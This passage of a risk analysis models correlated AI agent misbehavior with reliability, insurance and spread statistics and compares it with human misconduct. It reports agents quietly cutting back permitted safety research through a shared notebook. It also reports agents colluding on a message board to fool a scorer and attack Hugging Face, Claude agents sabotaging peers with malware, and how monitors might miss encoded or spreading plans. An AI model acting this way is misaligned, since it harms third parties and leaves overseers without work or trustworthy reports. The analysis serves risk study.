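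The beta factor model can also describe the 10,000 instances. If *p* is one in 10,000 and β is 10%, a common cause makes every instance misbehave on one day in 100,000, and on other days incidents occur independently, at an average of 0.9 a day. The expected number of incidents is still one a day, and the chance of at least one is 59%, nearly as high as if all incidents were independent. But the variance is 1,000 times as large, almost entirely because of a day that would come about once in 274 years. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that the instances were independent.

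With this model, a common cause always disables the whole group. Real causes may disable two generators out of four, or only the instances that use one data center. The NRC therefore uses the *alpha factor model* for its own calculations, and recommends the beta factor for cases with little data or a need for simplicity. An alpha factor is the share of failure events that involve a given number of units. If plants recorded 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, and 95 involved one pump, three involved two and two involved all three, the factors would be α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. The chance of losing all three pumps is then

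(α₁*Q*)³ + (3/2)(α₁*Q*)(α₂*Q*) + α₃*Q*

With *Q* at one in 100, this is about one in 4,900, and nearly all of it comes from the last term. Only two of the 100 events disabled every pump, so misclassifying one of them would change the result by almost half.

Even the nuclear industry has few common-cause events to learn from. The NRC's database contains 341 from 1989 through 2021, across many kinds of equipment. Analysts therefore start with an estimate based on the pooled record of all the equipment, then adjust it with recent data for each type. According to the handbook, pooling such different equipment can make the estimates too high or too low, and the agency plans to use separate starting points for pumps, valves, strainers and generators.

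Analysts also have to decide which units belong in a group. They usually include only parts that back one another up within one system, mainly because plants collect data that way. When staff studied similar parts in different reactors at the same site, they found that only about a tenth of the recorded events affected more than one reactor, so they now multiply the usual factors by 0.1 in such cases. Parts with different designs can still share a weakness. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one system. A developer that runs one model in ten products would similarly have to decide whether to count its instances as one group or ten.

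### Estimating the correlation from rare events

A shared disposition is hard to detect from the records of a single deployment. In the hidden-fault example, a harmless model would have zero incidents every day and a faulty one would have about 80 to 120. Either way, the daily counts would vary about as much as they would if episodes were independent. The large variance comes from not knowing in advance which model the firm has, so estimating it takes data from many deployments. Similarly, the Saxon records were useful because they covered thousands of families.

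If one model in 100 had the fault, a researcher would have to examine about 300 models, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Developers have far fewer models than that. At the same rate, 20 models in a row would have an 82% chance of all being without the fault. Past models would also be weak evidence about the next model's risk unless they resembled it in training and use.

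Shared triggers are easier to detect because they make some days worse than others within one deployment. For independent rare events, the variance of the daily counts should be about equal to their average, so the manager can look for shared triggers by comparing the two. But a trigger that occurs once in several years may never appear in the record. The NRC notes the same difficulty with estimates for particular causes. If a design fault strongly tends to disable several units but has rarely occurred, the data will understate that tendency.

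A manager may have to try several values of ρ and see whether the decision changes. The NRC recommends this kind of sensitivity calculation for failures that cross between reactors. In the $1 million example, the two equally likely rates give a ρ of 0.0001, which adds almost nothing to the cost, while the hidden fault gives a ρ of 0.0099, which raises the cost 90-fold. A firm that can't rule out the higher value has a reason to hire more investigators or run fewer instances at once.

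### Bounds without independence

We can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating the best and worst cases over every possible kind of dependence. Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding worked out these limits. If *m* agents succeed with probabilities *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, the chance that all of them succeed is at most the smallest of these probabilities. It is at least *s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ − (*m* − 1), or zero if that sum is negative. As before, the chance is highest when failures coincide as much as possible and lowest when they never coincide.

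These limits are often too wide to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the lower limit is zero whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/*m* or less. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could therefore all succeed together anywhere from 0% to 75% of the time. For the firm with 10,000 instances, the limits put the chance of a clean day between 0% and 99.99%, as described earlier.

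Knowing the correlation still leaves a wide range for the chance of at least one incident. If the manager knew that *p* was exactly one in 10,000 and ρ exactly 1/101, that chance could be anywhere from about 1% to 63% among mixture models. It could be as high as 99% if arrangements in which incidents tend to be spread apart were also allowed.

The range shrinks if researchers record how often larger groups succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four agents on the same 717 tasks, and all four passed on 53.3% of them. They then calculated the lowest chance of all four passing that was consistent with the measured success rates for single agents and smaller groups, allowing for sampling error. Using only the rates for single agents and pairs, this lower bound was 24.6% with 95% confidence. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

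This method assumes nothing about how the agents depend on one another, but it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one stream. An outage affecting a whole morning's work would violate that assumption. The method is also hard to apply to a large fleet with rare incidents. Ten thousand instances form almost 50 million pairs, and hardly any pair would misbehave together. A researcher would have to assume that all the pairs are alike, and would then be relying on *p* and ρ again.

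### A fitted model can be confidently wrong

Limits this wide may lead an analyst to choose a plausible model of the dependence, fit it to the data and report the result with a margin of error, an approach that Bhardwaj and colleagues prove can go wrong in a way that more data makes worse. Their example uses a standard engineering model, the *one-factor Gaussian copula*, in which one hidden quantity with a bell-shaped distribution affects every agent's chance of success.

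If three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and any two both succeed on 46.5%, the fitted copula puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%. A different pattern of dependence gives the same figures for single agents and pairs, but only a 33.0% chance that all three succeed. An analyst can't distinguish the two patterns using only data on single agents and pairs, however many tasks the agents run.

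The margin of error accounts only for the limited number of tasks. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, while the gap of 6.2 percentage points between the two patterns stays the same. With enough tasks, the analyst's whole reported range will lie above the true figure. The theorem covers the case where the fitted model is too optimistic. If the model is too pessimistic, the guarantee is overly cautious but still valid.

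Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated both patterns, 200 times for each number of tasks, and checked how often a 95% lower bound on the success rate was below the true rate. When the copula was the right model, the bound held in 94% to 96% of simulations. When the other pattern was the true one, it held in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks, 7% with 500 and 1% with 2,000. An analyst would not have seen any sign of this problem in the single and pair rates. An earlier version of the paper reported the same collapse in simulations that generated data only from the copula, but the researchers withdrew that result because a correctly chosen model can't fail in this way.

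The false pattern was chosen as the worst one consistent with the data, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents would mislead an analyst this badly. When groups are small, an analyst can also avoid the error by recording how often all three agents succeed together and estimating that figure directly, without the copula.

That remedy is not available for 10,000 instances and a fault that may affect one model in 100. Suppose the two-rate model is true, and an analyst fits a beta-binomial to its average and correlation. The analyst would put the chance of 80 or more incidents in a day at 0.3%, when it is about 1%. Records of more deployments would make the estimates of *p* and ρ more precise, but the beta-binomial would still give a chance near 0.3%.

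## When misbehavior spreads from one instance to another

In all the calculations so far, instances misbehave together because they share a fault or run into the same problem, and no instance affects another. *Spread* means that misbehavior by one instance raises the chance of misbehavior by another. For example, an agent might leave a note in a shared file explaining how it got around a restriction, and a second agent might read the note and do the same. Preventing the first incident would then prevent the second. Spread raises the expected number of incidents above *pN*, while a shared disposition leaves it unchanged.

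### How many cases follow from one

Let *R* be the average number of further cases that each case directly causes. Epidemiologists use a similar number to describe how fast an infection spreads. An instance that misbehaves without any influence from others is a first case. It causes *R* further cases on average, those cause *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the mean size of a cluster, including the first case, is

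1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

If *p* is the chance that an episode produces a first case, the expected number of incidents in *N* episodes is *pN*/(1 − *R*). A firm whose 10,000 instances produce an average of one first case a day would average two incidents a day if *R* is 0.5, and ten if *R* is 0.9. The table also assumes that the number of further cases each case causes follows a Poisson distribution.

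| *R* | Mean cluster | First cases that cause no others | Expected incidents in a day | Variance of the daily count | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 | 8 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 10 | 1,000 | 63% |

Spread between instances doesn't change the chance of at least one incident, because a day with no first case has no incidents. When *R* is 0.9, the mean cluster has ten cases, but about two in five clusters contain only one. A manager who has investigated three or four isolated incidents could easily conclude that misbehavior doesn't spread at this firm.

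When *R* is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the number of incidents. Lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected number, from ten a day to five. To get the same result by retraining the model, the developer would have to halve the rate of first cases.

At *R* = 1, each case leads on average to one more, so the average cluster size, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, would be limited only by the number of available instances. Any single cluster would still die out eventually, but about 8% of first cases would lead to clusters of 100 or more.

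When *R* is above 1, a cluster either dies out early or grows large. If *R* is 1.5 and each of the firm's 10,000 instances can misbehave only once, about 42% of clusters die out early. The other 58% grow to about 5,800 instances and stop because too few unaffected ones remain.

### Larger deployments and isolated tests

*R* is the number of instances a case reaches times the chance that each one follows it. If every instance can read a shared file, the number reached grows with the deployment, and so does *R*.

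Suppose each misbehaving instance at a firm leaves a note that all the others read, and each reader has a one in 20,000 chance of imitating it. With 10,000 instances, *R*, the average number of imitators per incident, is 0.5, and one first case a day leads to two incidents in total. With 18,000 instances, *R* is 0.9, and 1.8 first cases a day lead to 18 incidents, so 80% more instances produce nine times as many incidents. At 20,000 instances, *R* reaches 1. If each instance could read notes from only 50 others, however, *R* would stay the same as the firm grew.

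A test that runs each instance in isolation measures only the rate of first cases. If *R* is 0.9 in the deployment, a forecast from such a test will be ten times too low, however many runs the tester makes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that tests of a single agent can't show how a larger group would develop. He found almost no tests of groups in the reports that developers publish with new models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

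### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest known case in which agents drew one another into misbehavior. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board.

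On July 8, OpenAI began a series of tests using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness could not be used to break in. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that all the agents used to install software, and one agent turned the service into a message board.

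More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By July 13 about 1,200 had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they put most of their effort into finding ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented this check. The agents had inferred its existence from the ExploitGym paper, and the board's founder passed the mistaken belief on to a newcomer that became one of the main organizers.

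Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to make the company's servers release unrelated data. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of others left what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. About 700 agents took part. Investigators analyzed one period of the attack and found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during it joined quickly.

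The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. The main reasons they gave for joining were that helping the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful and that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson quotes an agent that decided to continue because of "peers doing it". Written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a decision.

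Some agents did far more than others to involve their peers. One organizer sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that organizer, directly or through others. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. Several agreed, and their runs crashed or ended early.

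In the simple model, the mean cluster size depends only on the average *R*. But if a few instances cause most of the further cases, cluster sizes vary more. Most first cases then cause no further cases, while a cluster that reaches an instance that is good at organizing others can grow very large.

The attack faded on July 12, after many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that had been identified. The investigators could not determine why so many runs stopped then. The agents had also found little that helped them fool the scorer.

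### How much of the attack was spread

Averaging the cases caused per participant in a finished cluster doesn't give *R*. In the transmission model, every participant except the first has one parent, so a cluster of 700 always averages 699/700, or 0.999, and a cluster of two always averages 0.5, whatever *R* is. The cluster's size is more informative. A single first case would lead to 700 or more cases about once in 13,000 times if *R* were 0.9, and about 3% of the time if *R* were 1. Since the attack also grew to hundreds of agents within a day, *R* was probably well above 1 during its early growth.

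This calculation assumes that each agent joined because of another. But the agents also shared a common cause, because OpenAI gave many of them impossible tasks at about the same time, and they had similar dispositions. Some agents set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, so the idea of a board did not depend on a single unusual agent. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared an early board without noticing what it was, and that agents eventually set it up again. This suggests that removing one founder would not have prevented all communication.

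The attack seems to have depended much more on spread. One agent found the way in, and most of the others joined only after reading about it. Agents also shared tools that others could not have built in the time available, which made joining easier and more tempting. Even so, nobody knows how many of the 700 would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. To measure this, researchers would have to compare agents that could see the board with similar agents that could not, but Wijk and colleagues analyzed only agents that had taken part in the board.

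The figure of over 90% therefore describes a selected group. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mainly have given agents a justification for what they were already inclined to do. He suggests this may explain why no agent is known to have reported the attack or tried to stop it. An agent that had a task it could complete and no reason to cheat might have reacted very differently to the same messages.

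The test conditions were also unusual. Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring systems and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. In an ordinary deployment, a model might decline to take part, or a monitor might stop it. Anderson adds that the public doesn't know how much safety training the models had received.

The attack also doesn't measure how readily one model's instances influence one another, because the agents came from more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Some of the misbehavior may therefore have spread between models with different weights, and the figures don't show how much of the spread was due to shared weights and how much to a shared situation. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, played an important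 role in making them defer to others. If so, *R* depends partly on a training choice that developers could change.

The evidence also has some gaps. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and they had to reconstruct the timing of messages. A small fraction of the communication was missing from their data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent disguised the command it was running at least once. These disguises appeared to be small tests, but they mean the record is not a perfect account of what the agents did.

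### Channels between instances

Misbehavior can spread between instances only if something one instance produces becomes input for another. Redwood Research's May 2026 post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes several ways this could happen. Agents that work on the same code could leave comments or examples that encourage others to behave badly, even without intending to. They could also influence one another through text on the internet. The post gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

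Other channels would require an agent to gain more control. An agent running without authorization inside an AI company could alter the standing instructions or memory files that other instances receive. It could also interfere with the servers that run the model, which would affect instances without any text passing between them. Redwood Research considers this kind of spread unlikely with current models because they can't reliably carry out long plans or avoid notice. But it expects the risk to grow as models become more capable and companies give them more lasting memory.

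The post argues that a model could look safe in testing and still be affected, because a harmful goal might arise only in a rare situation that testers never reproduce, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. If that goal gives the instance a reason to recruit others, *p* could be very low while *R* is high. If one episode in 10 million produced a first case, a company running a million episodes a day would wait an average of ten days for one. If *R* was 1.5, more than half of such cases would then take off.

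Anderson separates spread between agents from spread out of a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website. Here, the second counts as a common cause if the harmful content was there from the start. If a web page provokes misbehavior in 500 agents, all 500 are first cases, and *R* can still be zero. The misbehavior spreads when agents add to the page and so provoke more agents. Correcting the page once ends a common cause, but if instances keep reproducing the content elsewhere, the company has to find every copy or cut off access to the copies.

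Besides imitating one another, agents can provoke one another into misbehaving. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents slightly different goals in one codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some sabotaged others with increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself. An instance that would have behaved well alone may therefore misbehave when another instance attacks or interferes with it. Developers would miss this kind of spread if they looked only for copied behavior.

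Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of misaligned ideas or behavior spreading between agents is easy to mitigate at present. He adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in a real group of agents. The Hugging Face agents exchanged messages for days, built shared tools and developed their own ways of dividing work, which a short experiment with prepared messages might not reproduce.

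Filtering may also work less well for some kinds of influence. Anderson cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on associations that pass between agents through seemingly unrelated text, which a filter for harmful content could miss. Redwood Research raises the same possibility for shared code, but expects that any resulting serious misbehavior in current models would be noticeable, even if its cause was not.

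### Anthropic's argument that spread is limited

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily inside the company and released to only a few outside customers. It identifies two kinds of information that could make many instances dangerous, an unusual input that brings out misaligned behavior and a complex plan that tells different instances what to do. Anthropic expects the way it deploys the model to often stop either kind from spreading widely unnoticed.

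The argument rests mainly on the channels instances can use. A Claude session that wanted to influence others could edit shared code, send messages within the company or ask a user to post something online, but automated monitors or employees may read the text in each case. Anthropic accepts that instances might write in a way people can't interpret, or find a channel nobody monitors. It considers this risk low because the model didn't seem to use encoded reasoning in training, and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that monitors can't decode.

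Anthropic then argues that scale makes spread easier to detect. If a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. If each affected instance independently had a 1% chance of drawing attention, a cluster of 300 would go unnoticed only about 5% of the time. The first attempt to spread a plan might also fail but leave evidence that alerts staff before a later attempt succeeds.

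This makes large clusters less likely to stay hidden, but it doesn't put a limit on *R*. It also works only if the chances of detecting each case are independent. If the monitors can't recognize a certain kind of misbehavior, they may miss all 300 cases for the same reason. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of what its several kinds of monitors covered in August. One monitor checked a random quarter of the text from common coding agents in which a tool call might have a significant effect. If it recognized every case it checked, it would miss a cluster of ten only about 6% of the time, but even checking all the text would not help if it couldn't recognize the behavior.

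The speed of an attack also matters, because Anthropic limits its claim to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within a day. The attack shows that agents can turn a service meant for installing software into a channel their developer never intended. It doesn't show that Anthropic's monitors would have failed, because OpenAI had turned its own monitors off.

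Communication outside Anthropic is harder to monitor, and the company acknowledges that harmful plans could spread between agents on the open internet. It judged the risk low for Mythos Preview because few people outside the company could use it, and because any instance that brought such a plan back inside would face the usual controls. The first reason would not apply to a model that millions of people use.

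Redwood Research calls the analysis largely good and agrees with its estimate of the present risk, but objects that Anthropic hardly uses the analysis in the rest of its assessment. In its overall rating, the company considers the model's motivations at the start of deployment, and none of its listed routes to serious harm deals directly with one instance spreading its misalignment to others. Redwood Research also notes that the argument relies on Mythos Preview being poor at careful, hidden planning, which a later model may do better. At the time of the post, the latest comparable documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not discuss this kind of spread. Anderson, who also read Anthropic's August assessment, finds it thoughtful but thinks the company still underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failures.

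### A refusal that spread through a notebook

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a smaller case of spread inside the company, in which the behavior was arguably cautious. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article about the report, covers it in detail. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to look for training data that seemed harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned, as part of a study of the problem. The agents shared a notebook, submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system, and rarely dealt directly with researchers.

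One agent was uneasy about the task, which it saw as a search for ways around safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but it decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and several later agents, though not necessarily all, did the same as it had. The agents that refused still did part of the work, so the scores kept rising as usual. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook.

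The case partly supports Anthropic's argument from April. The agents wrote their reasons in plain language, and a person eventually found them. But the automated scoring gave no warning, and the discovery depended on someone wondering why the work was slow. According to the article, Anthropic worried about what might happen if agents stopped recording such decisions in shared text. A person who looked in the notebook would then find no record of them, and the slow progress might look like the result of a hard research problem.

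The notebook probably doesn't fully explain the later refusals. The agents had the same weights and the same task, so some of the later ones might have refused without reading anyone else's reasons. A comparison with agents that had no shared notebook would show how much the first decision influenced the others, but neither account describes such a comparison.

People also disagree about whether the refusal was a fault. thezvi points out that new ways to make models misaligned could be used for harm, and questions whether Anthropic should want a model to comply with such a request. He objects more to the agents' silence, because he thinks an agent should be free to refuse part of a task openly. He attributes the incident to a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, rather than to bad motives in the model.

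The formula for clusters works for any behavior that one instance can pass to another. If a reasonable refusal has an *R* of 0.9, one objection leads ten agents to hold back on average. An operator might welcome this when the task is dangerous, but it could also stop ten agents from doing useful safety research because one of them misunderstood its purpose. Closing the notebook would stop both kinds of refusal from spreading, but it would also stop agents from sharing results and warnings, and the operator provided it for that purpose.

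## Adding up risk over many people, and how copies differ

Employers had to plan for rare misbehavior long before they had AI agents. Since the 19th century they have been able to buy insurance against theft by their staff. The insurer needs to know only roughly how many clerks will steal, not which ones. This works well when the thefts are largely independent, but the actions of copies of one model often aren't. Human workers don't act fully independently either, so a fair comparison depends on how far each group is from independence.

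### How pooling makes losses predictable

*Pooling* means combining many independent risks so that the total loss becomes predictable. Suppose an insurer covers employees who each have a 1% chance per year of stealing $20,000. The expected loss is $200 per employee, regardless of how many are covered. The standard deviation of the number of thefts grows with the square root of the number of employees, *N*, so it shrinks as 1/√*N* relative to the expected number. With 100 employees, the insurer expects one theft, give or take one. With a million, it expects 10,000, give or take 100, or 1%.

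The insurer has to charge more than $200 to cover its losses in a bad year. Suppose it adds two standard deviations. The table shows the resulting premium per employee, first for independent thefts and then for thefts with an intraclass correlation, ρ, of 0.001.

| Employees covered | Relative spread, independent | Premium, independent | Relative spread, ρ = 0.001 | Premium, ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
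| 100 | 99% | $598 | 104% | $617 |
| 10,000 | 10% | $240 | 33% | $332 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | $204 | 31% | $326 |

If the thefts are independent, the extra charge almost disappears as the pool grows. With the small correlation, the relative spread stops shrinking at about 31%, and covering a hundred times as many people reduces the premium by only $6. For a million employees, the insurer then needs a reserve of $126 million above the expected loss, compared with $4 million if the thefts are independent.

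The limit follows from the variance formula given earlier. For large *N*, the relative spread approaches

√(ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*)

When ρ comes from uncertainty about a shared rate, this limit is that uncertainty divided by the rate. An insurer that knows only that the rate is 1%, give or take 0.31 percentage points, can't predict the total loss to better than 31%, however many people it covers. The same correlation matters more when misbehavior is rarer. If ρ stays at 0.001 but the rate is one in 10,000, the limit is 316%.

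Insurers estimate the rate of employee theft from past claims. A record of 100 thefts in 10,000 employee-years gives the rate to within about 20%, and a record 100 times as long gives it to within 2%. The estimate is useful only if next year's employees and working conditions resemble those in the record.

### How often people misbehave

A rate of human wrongdoing needs a count of offenders and a count of the people who could have offended. Few sources give both.

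Some of the best data concern American financial advisers, whose disciplinary histories are public. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's sanction. About 0.6% had new misconduct recorded in any given year.

Shop workers get caught more often. Jack L. Hayes International, a consultancy that surveys large American retailers, found in the early 2010s that the companies caught roughly one employee in 40 stealing each year. Over 250 working days, that is about one in 10,000 per employee per day, which is also the rate assumed for the firm with 10,000 workers.

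Spying is far rarer. Katherine Herbig, in a 2017 study for a US Defense Department research center, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. In the 2010s, more than four million people were eligible for access to classified information. If that many had been eligible throughout the period, the rate would be under one per million eligible people per year. But the number eligible was different in earlier decades, and some of the 209 had no clearance.

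These rates differ by a factor of tens of thousands, partly because they describe different acts by different people. They also count only offenders who were caught. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much fraud by large American companies goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had already begun. The researchers concluded from the increase in detected fraud that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Nobody knows whether the same fraction applies to shop theft or spying.

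Other well-known figures have no usable denominator. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners often cites an estimate that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, but the figure is a typical guess by its members. Its 2024 report describes 1,921 cases that members had investigated, so it shows what detected fraud looks like, but not how many employees commit fraud.

Comparisons between people and AI models are therefore weak. An adviser's record for a year of work contains only what a client or regulator noticed and pursued. OpenAI's graders checked every reply in a sample and counted false claims about tool results that few customers would have reported. If a compliance officer read every sentence an adviser wrote to clients, the measured human rate would probably rise a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the kind of harm, not its frequency. They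 cite cases such as Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state, but they give no rate for people or models.

### People fail together too

In the fraud examiners' surveys, around half of employee fraud cases involve two or more people working together. Those cases usually cost more, since a bookkeeper and a manager acting together can get around a rule that each payment needs two signatures.

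Employees can also misbehave in the same way without coordinating. In 2016, American regulators fined Wells Fargo because its staff had opened many accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for such conduct. Many of them worked in different branches and had never met, but they all faced the same aggressive sales targets. The targets were a common cause, like the broken permission server in the earlier example.

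Misconduct also spreads between colleagues. Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham tested this with financial advisers who gained co-workers they hadn't chosen when their firms merged. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the new co-workers had a history of it. The researchers estimated that each case leads to 0.59 more cases on average. In the cluster formula from the previous section, a mean cluster size of 1.59 cases corresponds to an *R* of 0.37. This is well below the level at which clusters can grow without limit, but high enough that a firm counting each adviser as a separate risk would miss more than a third of the cases.

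Nuclear engineers have a standard way to allow for such dependence, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook. An analyst estimates the chance *p* that a worker gets a step wrong. If the worker or a colleague has just made an error on a related step, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence and raises the chance to match. The chance becomes (1 + 19*p*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate and (1 + *p*)/2 for high. The table shows the results when *p* is 1%.

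| Dependence | Chance of an error after a previous error | Chance that both steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Each formula can be rewritten as *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), with ρ equal to 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2, so the dependence levels are intraclass correlations. Even low dependence is 50 times the correlation that undermined the insurer's pool. Under low dependence, the chance of an error after a previous one is at least 5%, even for a worker who errs only once in a million steps.

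Analysts choose a level by judging how close the two steps are in time and place, whether the same people do them, and how stressed the workers are. Swain and Guttmann also set the sizes of the levels largely by judgment. The levels describe closely linked actions, such as one operator setting a valve and another checking it, and would be far too high for two employees picked at random from a large firm.

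The same scale can describe AI agents that check one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents running the same model. High dependence would predict that the second agent failed on 69% of the tasks where the first had failed. It actually failed on 92% of them, well above "high" on a scale designed for people, though the handoff probably accounts for part of it.

### A hundred developers and a hundred copies

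Suppose a software company employs 100 developers who each complete ten tasks a day. Ninety-nine of them never misbehave, and one misbehaves in one task out of 100. A second company has 100 instances of one model do the same work, and the model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. Both companies complete 1,000 tasks a day and average one incident every ten working days.

After an incident, the first company identifies and dismisses the developer responsible. If one applicant in 100 is like that developer, the replacement is probably honest, and the company can expect its next incident in about 1,000 working days, or four years. The second company ends the session of the instance that misbehaved, but still expects an incident every ten days. To reduce that rate, it has to change something all 100 copies share, such as their weights, instructions or access.

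The example makes dismissal look more effective than it often is. Egan and colleagues found that advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Since 7% of advisers had a record, they would account for about 35% of new cases, and advisers with clean records would account for the other 65%. Among police officers, the gain may be smaller. Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan used records from Chicago to simulate replacing the riskiest 10% of officers, identified from their early careers, with officers of middling risk. Over ten years, use of force would have fallen by only 4% to 6%. If most human misbehavior comes from ordinary people in bad situations, removing one offender does little, just as removing one copy does, and the remedy in both cases is to change the situation.

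An employer can check a job applicant's debts, references and criminal record, but can't put the applicant through the same temptation 3,000 times. Testers can do that with an AI model, and the result applies to every copy. However, any fault they miss is also in every copy. If one applicant in 100 is dishonest and screening misses one dishonest applicant in ten, a firm that hires 100 people should expect 0.1 dishonest hires and has less than a 0.5% chance of two or more. If a model has the same 1% chance of being faulty and testers are equally likely to miss the fault, a firm that uses 100 copies should also expect 0.1 faulty workers, but it has about a 0.1% chance that all 100 are faulty.

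People also hold back because they fear the consequences. An employee who steals may lose a salary, a pension or their freedom, but an instance has nothing similar to lose when its session ends. The threat to people is weaker than it looks, though. In the adviser data, about half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of these found new ones in the industry within a year. The prospect of inspection can also affect models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and they responded by looking for ways to fool it. A developer can penalize misbehavior during training, which would affect all copies but could also teach them to hide it.

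Human staff change gradually. If a firm replaces a fifth of its employees each year, most of next year's workforce will already have a record there. A company that switches to a new model replaces all 100 workers at once, and the old model's record may predict the new model's behavior poorly, as it did for several kinds of misbehavior when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. A developer can at least measure the new rates quickly, which no employer could do with new staff.

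Human conspirators have to find one another, and anyone they approach may refuse and report them. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases in the fraud examiners' 2024 report, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Instances of an AI model normally have no contact with one another, which makes a conspiracy harder to start. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none is known to have reported it. Copies may therefore conspire less often than human workers but in much larger groups, though a single case from an unusual test is weak evidence for either claim.

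Governments have spent decades building programs to vet, monitor and counsel staff with access to secrets, but most of the rules refer to "a person". Pistillo and colleagues suggest that because these programs may not cover AI models, a model could pose a greater risk than an employee with the same access. New rules could remove this difference in coverage without any change to the model.

### How insurers treat AI

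Most insurers have so far covered AI agents without having decided to. An older policy against hacking or professional negligence neither mentions nor excludes AI, so the insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having charged for them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Koyejo and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. They compare it to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers and customers spent about a decade arguing over what old policies covered.

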